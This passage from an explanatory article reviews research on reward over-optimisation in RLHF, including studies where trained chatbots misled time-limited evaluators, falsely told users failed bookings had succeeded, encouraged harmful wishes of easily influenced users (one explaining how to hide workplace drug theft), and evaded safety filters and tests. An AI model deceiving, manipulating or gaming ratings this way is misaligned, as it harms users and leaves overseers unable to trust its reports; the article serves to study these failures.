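where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original model. More optimisation helps until $K$ is about as large as $\log M$. Beyond that, the data can't support further gains, and the developer risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain increased in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. More ratings help, but with steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, which fits the view that careless clicks are a limited problem. However, the study only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged chatbot, and it had no human raters.

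Developers might be able to avoid the fall by collecting new ratings as the answers change. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final score by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. Because the gain grows with $\log k$, each extra round would add less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds and found a similar pattern. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below 0. After four rounds, it stayed positive even when the chatbot had moved just as far from the original model. However, the gains levelled off after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. Keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting each round from the original model worked best. Chatbots that carried on from an over-optimised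 version often failed to recover. The chatbot had only 410 million parameters and the labels were again simulated, so the number of useful rounds could differ for a commercial product.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measures quality by accuracy on legal questions rather than by another reward model's score. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The model had still diverged very little from the original, so a limit on divergence might not have caught the problem. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' warning that small, well-targeted changes can greatly alter behaviour.

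By the end of training, the legal model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. A single model in a specialised field can't show how often such collapses happen, but in this case charm seems to have replaced quality.

### How much of the gain was length?

Answers can charm people in odd ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. A chatbot that Meta trained on heart reactions began to say "bye" often. Length is easier to study because a computer can count it.

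Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons, then sorted the answers from before and after training into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group. Length can't explain any improvement within a group, so they attributed the rest of the overall gain to longer answers. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

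| Comparisons | How the better answer was chosen | Length before | Length after | Share of reward gain from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: general questions | Human raters | 100 | 230 | 98% |
| Stack: technical questions | Upvotes on a website | 203 | 257 | 47% |
| RLCD: conversations | Automatic labels | 59 | 94 | 73% |

The 98% for WebGPT is somewhat uncertain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the share was still 85%. Upvotes are the closest of the three to ordinary user ratings, and length explained less than half of the gain from them. This may be because people with technical questions care more about other features, but the Stack answers also had little room to grow because they were close to the maximum length from the start.

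The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer was to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. The figures were 59% and 58% for Stack, and 64% and 63% for RLCD. A reward based only on length thus did about as well as one learned from preferences.

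The judges may themselves favour long answers, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer on average than those from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to be more descriptive. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

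In the WebGPT data, raters had only a mild preference for length, choosing the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons. But among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and training on those scores more than doubled the average length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most of the comparisons and relied heavily on a small number of easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won.

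Lambert adds that people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, tend to prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. In April 2025 Meta reached second place there with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The public version later ranked far lower. Lambert also argues that people value style in its own right, and users do benefit from answers that are easier to read or more fun. So not every rating gained through style is a failure, but this defense doesn't cover a longer answer that is also less accurate.

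Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length by balancing the comparisons, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little from those ratings apart from a preference for longer answers.

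## Can a model earn good ratings by misleading people?

Padding and needless apologies are fairly harmless ways to raise a rating, because users can see them. A false answer that looks true is worse, because the user who gives it a thumbs-up doesn't know it's wrong. Training on ratings could make such answers more common even if no developer intends it, because a wrong answer gets a better rating when its mistake is harder to spot.

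Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They separate three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward, which approximates that person's judgement. If training raises people's approval but not correctness, the model has only become more convincing.

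### Reading and programming against the clock

The experiment needed tasks with answers the researchers could check. In the reading task, the model got a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average.

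For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind and the other on visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 if not. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

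Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after reinforcement learning.

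| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't reflect a change in which questions the model failed. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing, so the trained model's arguments evidently led readers towards the wrong answer.

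Carelessness among the evaluators doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward. The programming result comes from only ten people, though, and its p-value of 0.049 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

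Both the original and trained versions of the reading model invented evidence. The original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version argued more consistently. It supported one wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its layout made the error easy to find.

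When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, its answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The misleading answers therefore seem to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had identified flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs. Their method did little better than guessing on the model trained with the flawed reward.

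### A reward model that couldn't see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to extend this work, so they examined its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they concluded that much of the effect might come from the setup. They dispute that the experiment shows how strong the incentive to mislead is in ordinary RLHF, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates such an incentive.

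Their main criticism concerns the reading task. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check the argument against the story and could reward only how plausible the argument sounded. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these extracts contained enough information to answer the question, and it rated about 88% of them as insufficient. A model that can't find the right answer can still learn to argue well for a guess. In their reruns, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

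The programming task had milder versions of this problem. The setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. They also told the reward model to trust only quotations that matched the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. So a reward learned from preferences led to more correct answers when the models had enough information.

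In a further run, the critics kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the missing story can't be the only reason accuracy fell in the original setup. The critics count only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking, but if the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the model may still be learning to sound right. They ran no human evaluation, so they can't tell whether people would have accepted more wrong answers.

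In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They say they hid the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article either. They also say that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they never told the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. The critics answer that the paper mentions neither the hidden passage nor the shortened inputs, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

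The critics are right that this was not a standard setup, and the size of the reading effect shouldn't be taken as typical of RLHF. But hiding the story from the reward model is somewhat realistic for users' ratings, since the user with the refund question hadn't read the fare rules either. Hiding most of the story from the model in training is harder to justify, because a chatbot can often find the answer. The danger is probably greatest when neither the chatbot nor the user knows the answer. The criticism applies less to the programming result, but that result comes from a small group and a reward that the researchers wrote by hand.

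### Training on simulated thumbs

The evaluators in that experiment were paid to find errors and had no personal stake in the answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied users who do have a stake. Language models played these users, because collecting such ratings from real people would have been expensive and, in some settings, unethical. Carroll, who led the study with Williams, later co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment.

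The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. The researchers had another model write about 128,000 opening situations, then repeated these steps:

1. The current chatbot talks with simulated users in a sample of the situations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For example, a 40% chance of a 6 and a 60% chance of an 8 give a score of 7.2.
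3. The researchers treat the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and discard the rest.
4. They train the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), works with separate good and bad examples, so nobody has to compare two answers to the same prompt.
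5. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

Training continued until the scores stopped rising. Because each round used conversations with the latest chatbot, any small change that pleased users could grow over several rounds.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
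| Booking | Apparent success, although the booking tool always failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on risky acts | A good experience after trying the risky act | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Harmful behaviour also increased significantly in Google's Gemma 2 models, including a larger one with 27 billion parameters.

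The booking result assumes the least about the users. They only have to be unable to see that the tool has failed, and they don't need to be gullible or want anything harmful. They tend to give the chatbot a bad rating if it admits the error, and they are pleased if it reports a successful booking. A real user would find out at the airport, long after rating the chatbot.

The setting on risky acts is the least realistic. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the risk always had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. People often enjoy their first cigarette or bet, but not always.

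### When only 2% of users are easily influenced

In these first experiments, harmful replies could earn good ratings from every user. This is implausible for therapy conversations, since many people who ask for help with drinking would dislike being told to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of users in that setting. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful wishes, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could also read a short profile of each user, like the notes a commercial chatbot may keep from earlier conversations. The profile described easily influenced users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

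Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the researchers showed the trained chatbot two profiles that differed only in the user's character traits, and it supported the harmful wish in only one case.

A simple calculation explains why such a small group is enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is easily influenced, given everything the chatbot can read about them. A harmful reply gains $g$ rating points with an easily influenced user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. It earns a higher rating on average when

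$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Suppose $g$ is 4 and $l$ is 6, so $p$ has to exceed 0.6. If the chatbot knows nothing about its users, $p$ is 0.02 and the harmful reply costs it points. But suppose a phrase in the profile appears for 90% of easily influenced users and 1% of the rest. Among users whose profiles contain the phrase, $p$ is then

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.9}{0.02\times 0.9 + 0.98\times 0.01} \approx 0.65,$$

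and the harmful reply pays off. About a third of the people who get it would not be easily influenced at all. With a perfect cue, $p$ is 1 however rare these users are, so what matters most is how well the chatbot can recognise them.

The cue doesn't need to mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of users, Williams and colleagues removed the character traits and made favourite colour the only difference, with easily influenced users liking red and the others blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the opening situations were identical, the chatbot could distinguish users only by their replies. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of those with the others. A real product has many more potential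 cues, including some that its developers would never think to check.

One disadvantage of user ratings, compared with annotators' ratings, is that they can reward a chatbot for exploiting an individual's weaknesses. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. But it may have information about a user's job, worries and earlier messages. This information can also make its answers more helpful, for example when it takes into account a user's earlier request for a vegan recipe. A training method that teaches the chatbot to use such details has no built-in way to distinguish a preference from a vulnerability.

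The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its replies, so it is poor evidence of an intention to manipulate. It does suggest that a developer who reads the reasoning may find a well-meaning explanation for a harmful reply.

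### Two remedies, and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of comparisons between safer and less safe replies. Even when these comparisons made up 75% of the training data, they didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much. General examples of good conduct apparently had little effect on behaviour that users kept rewarding in particular situations.

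For the second remedy, GPT-4o-mini checked conversations before the chatbot trained on them, and the researchers discarded those it judged harmful. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful replies;
- a longer set of written principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 discarded;
- the general instruction again, but with harmful conversations added to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarded.

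Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour and worked better than mixing in safety data. But no version was clearly best, and combining the finer harm score with the extra thumbs-down examples didn't give the full benefit of both.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned a different deception. It discouraged people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoided a bad rating for the failed tool, and the filter did not flag it as harmful. It may be worse for users, because they would eventually discover a false confirmation but might never question a remark about the weather.

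The filter had a different weakness in therapy talk and politics. It removed much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot still learned from borderline replies that passed, and then produced replies more extreme than any of them. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if the remaining ones are all biased in the same direction.

Testing may not catch such a chatbot. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a test for toxic language. The scores were often the same as the original model's, even when every simulated user in training was easily influenced. When only 2% of the users were easily influenced, the scores did not change. Adding safety data during training improved some scores, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful wishes in therapy conversations.

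General tests probably miss the behaviour of the 2% version because they don't contain the cues that trigger it. A test prompt with no profile of a dependent user gets the reply that most users would get. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, though nobody planted this one. Missing cues can't explain the unchanged scores when every user was easily influenced. In that case, the tests probably measured the wrong thing, since a chatbot can give a fair opinion of a poem and still tell a user with a gambling problem to buy another ticket.

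Checking replies to the kinds of prompts used in training works better. A language model acting as judge recognised most of the harmful therapy and political replies, but it was less reliable on replies about bookings and risky acts. This check also requires access to the training conversations, which outside testers rarely have.

### Do the simulated users decide the result?

One objection is that the researchers told the simulated users what to like. In therapy conversations, easily influenced users gave harmful encouragement good ratings because they were instructed to, so it's unsurprising that the chatbot learned to provide it. With different instructions, the same training might have produced a chatbot that was excellent at therapy.

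Williams and colleagues accept that their users don't represent users in general. They argue that a small minority is enough for manipulation to emerge, and that some real people very probably do give good ratings to a chatbot that manipulates them. People may like validation, judge too early, be unable to see what the chatbot did, or deliberately reward bad behaviour. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it would.

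This result answers the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users, but it doesn't show how many real users reward harmful replies, how consistently they do it, or whether a model could identify them from their messages. The simulation also had more and clearer feedback than a real product would get, since it scored every reply and then used the clearest cases. If real users rate 0.6% of answers, as the programmers in the Cider Chat study did, a million answers yield 6,000 ratings. Only 120 of these would come from the 2%, assuming they click as often as everyone else, and some would be noise. A model trained on a small product's ratings might never learn the pattern, but a product with a billion answers would have 120,000 such ratings.

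The researchers also cited the reading and programming experiment as evidence from real people, and suggested that its results probably underestimate what would happen with users. Carroll and his co-authors have since criticised the experiment, which weakens that evidence. The simulation is best read as evidence that, if a recognisable group of users rewards harmful replies, training can teach a chatbot to give those replies to that group alone. An average rating or a general test may not reveal this. Whether it happens in products depends on how real users rate replies.

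### Competing for an audience

A company may also train a model to win an audience from its competitors. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model wrote two versions of a message based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different backgrounds, who each gave their thoughts and chose the version they preferred.

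The researchers trained each model on the versions that won a majority. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results for the second method.

| Share of messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
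|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80, when the article reported at least 78.

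El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which make the changes sound larger than they are. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is a substantial change, but their headline figure for it is a 188.6% increase. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more of the audience, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful.

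When the researchers described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, training still made the messages more popular. On average, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harm fell slightly. This supports the objection that simulated audiences partly determine which harms appear.

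El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants saw two descriptions of a product, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version, and chose the one that made them more likely to buy it. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the improvement in the simulation. This is good evidence that a model trained on simulated preferences can also appeal to real people.

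Misleading claims appeared in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, up from 2.3%. That increase is far too small to explain a 6-point advantage, so the advantage isn't evidence that deception made the pitches appealing. Most of it must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Participants also chose between descriptions without buying the product, so they never discovered that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou note that real users might know more than the simulated ones and punish invented claims, which would reduce the problem. This seems likely for a watch case that buyers can inspect when it arrives, but less likely for a news story that few readers will check.

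## What happened when working chatbots were trained on hearts and thumbs?

Experiments with simulated users and small models can show how training on ratings might go wrong, but not how often it does in a product. Meta and OpenAI have both described training chatbots on their own users' reactions. Their accounts leave out some important numbers, and outsiders can't check the rest. But the users were real, and the companies tested new versions by randomly assigning users to them.

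### Hearts for Meta AI

Han and colleagues worked on Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant. Users can press and hold a message to send a heart, and they do so most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

Before choosing hearts, the researchers checked which reactions were linked to retention (a new user still being active in the second week). Users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% better odds of staying, after adjusting for how much they used the assistant that day. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% better, while a higher share of thumbs down was linked to 7% worse odds.

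This doesn't show that a chatbot can keep users by collecting more hearts, because someone who likes the assistant from the start will probably both send hearts and come back. Ten percentage points is also a huge difference when only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million messages. They raised the share with a heart to 10%, since a model can learn little from data with almost no hearts. On later conversations, it scored a random message with a heart above a random one without 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85). This may partly reflect the kind of conversation in which people send hearts, rather than the quality of the reply.

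A second test largely avoids that problem. The researchers gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten versions of the assistant, so any differences in predicted score had to come from the replies. They then compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts when Meta tried that version on live users. The correlation was 0.95. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the test couldn't show how accurate the predictions would be for a version that had.

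Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
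| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer answers don't explain the extra hearts. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may well be what people want.

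The helpfulness score is itself a proxy, since it comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Han and colleagues report the drops as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a score with no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56% of the time, and 0.07 points means 52%. The drop was therefore slight for the moderate version and noticeable for the aggressive one. The heart-trained versions may also have improved, but less than the baseline, which was trained only on helpfulness and safety.

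The reward model for hearts also tended to penalise proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering such examples out of the training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but unsafe replies still became slightly more common.

### Why saying goodbye paid

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often send a heart to close a conversation that went well, so the heart on a farewell may be for an earlier answer. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and training then made farewells more common, whether or not the conversation was over. When one user greeted the moderate version, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Another user typed gibberish to the aggressive version several times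 and got a goodbye nearly every time.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as whether the user needed anything else. Many people will be glad to get fewer of these, but when a refund depends on the type of ticket, the chatbot needs to ask which type the user has, and training on hearts does little to encourage that.

The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The share of replies containing it rose by 2.1 percentage points in the aggressive version. If those replies were twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total, compared with the 28% increase that Meta measured. Farewells without the word would add something, but most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone, which affected far more replies than the goodbyes did and is harder to judge.

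Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, because it didn't repeat its farewells. But its reply to the greeting ended the conversation too early, and its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. A developer who looks only for repeated goodbyes could miss a milder form of the same behavior.

This differs from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the reward model's score rose while the rating it was supposed to predict fell. Meta's users did send more hearts, by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one, while the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%. The reward model somewhat overestimated the increase but predicted its direction correctly. The problem was that hearts were an incomplete measure of quality. A more accurate reward model would probably have taught the assistant the same habits, because people do send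 hearts to farewells and cheerful messages.

Hearts were especially incomplete on matters of fact. Users sent them for factual answers that seemed correct to them. Han and colleagues found that the reward model did poorly at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. That is a much narrower use than their description of hearts as a solid proxy for user satisfaction suggests. They recommend combining the reward model with separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety before releasing a new version.

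### How much the live test proves

The share of messages with a heart rose 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. In every version, nearly all messages got no heart, so the test is weak evidence of what most users thought of most replies. A warmer reply may also just draw more hearts from people who were already satisfied.

Han and colleagues measured the same outcome they had trained on. Training on hearts evidently produces more hearts, which was not guaranteed. But the published results of the live test don't include retention, although the link between hearts and retention was a main reason for choosing this signal. If that link were causal and held for such small changes, an increase of 0.028 percentage points in hearts would improve a user's odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

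The published error bars are also probably too narrow. Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions, and one user can send many prompts. Someone who often sends hearts adds many of them to whichever version they happen to get.

This matters little for the aggressive version, whose result would stay statistically significant even if the variance were eight times what the researchers assumed. The moderate version's 9.7% is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and a variance just 20% larger would make the result insignificant. A developer who preferred the moderate version because it loses little helpfulness would therefore have only weak evidence that it received more hearts at all.

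### AI characters and engagement

Nie and colleagues had a more openly commercial goal, which was to increase engagement with Meta's AI characters. People use these characters mainly for entertainment and company. The team measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters over a week, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. It calculated margins of error from each user's total for the week, which avoids the problem with the heart test.

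Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and the spring of 2025 and tested each against the then-current one for seven days. The table also shows two win rates, which measure how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to its predecessor's. One is based on conversations from ordinary users and the other on internal conversations, mostly by annotators and specialists.

| Version | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal | Breadth | Depth |
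|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Six of the eight versions increased both breadth and depth, four of them by a statistically significant amount. Nie and colleagues count seven, but by their own figures V8 increased depth while breadth fell slightly. This is still a good record for a product that people use voluntarily, and it shows that a developer can train a chatbot to hold people's attention.

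This record is weaker evidence about thumbs and hearts, because the main reward came from annotators who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. Some of the gains also had nothing to do with ratings. In one test, for example, letting characters create pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. In another, training the model on prompts from recent conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training the same model on prompts from older ones.

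Meta's two measures do not show whether the users benefited. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session can get longer because the user values it or because the user fails to stop, and both measures would rise in either case. The characters did become better at keeping to the personality their creators had specified. In mildly challenging conversations, V2 broke its character's instructions in 26.6% of cases and V8 in 5.8%. But V7 solved only 50.5% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. That loss may be acceptable in this product, since few people ask a fictional character for help with mathematics, but it would not be in a general assistant.

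### Four biases in users' reactions

The team also trained models to predict five user actions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, sending a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. Thumbs-up and continued conversation mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But the team decided against using any of the five as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

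People often left a clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the answer that followed. A reward model that learns from these clicks favours long answers over questions, even when the question made the good answer possible. Users also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with sycophancy in ChatGPT. Something similar happened with Meta AI's goodbyes.

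The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and creating images. A reward model could therefore predict many reactions from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. Reward models also gave too much weight to the mood of the user's earlier messages.

These biases probably cause different problems. A preference for long answers or compliments changes which of two replies to the same message scores higher. The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for both replies, so their effects largely cancel out. They make the reward model look more accurate than it is, and its scores reflect the replies themselves less, but they don't necessarily push the chatbot towards a particular bad habit.

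Training on hearts encouraged Meta AI to end conversations, while rewarding continued conversation would encourage a chatbot to prolong them. Neither result shows how long the user wanted to talk. Pang and colleagues saw something like the second effect with BlenderBot, which asked more questions when they selected messages likely to get a reply.

Meta kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation, in a smaller role, as additional scores for choosing which of several candidate replies to add to the chatbot's training examples. Nie and colleagues note that it is still an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

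### The version that failed

V12, from November 2024, did very well on user traffic, where the reward model scored its replies higher than the older version's 70.7% of the time. On internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%, so the older version usually scored higher there. The team had expected a large gain, but in the live test depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The fall in depth is only just statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −5.6% to −0.2%.

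Nie and colleagues conclude that they optimised the chatbot so hard that the reward model's scores for its responses became unreliable. Their tests of reward models support this explanation. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September data, but only 56% to 58% of those in later batches. Guessing would give 50%. As the chatbot and its conversations changed, an older reward model became much less accurate within weeks.

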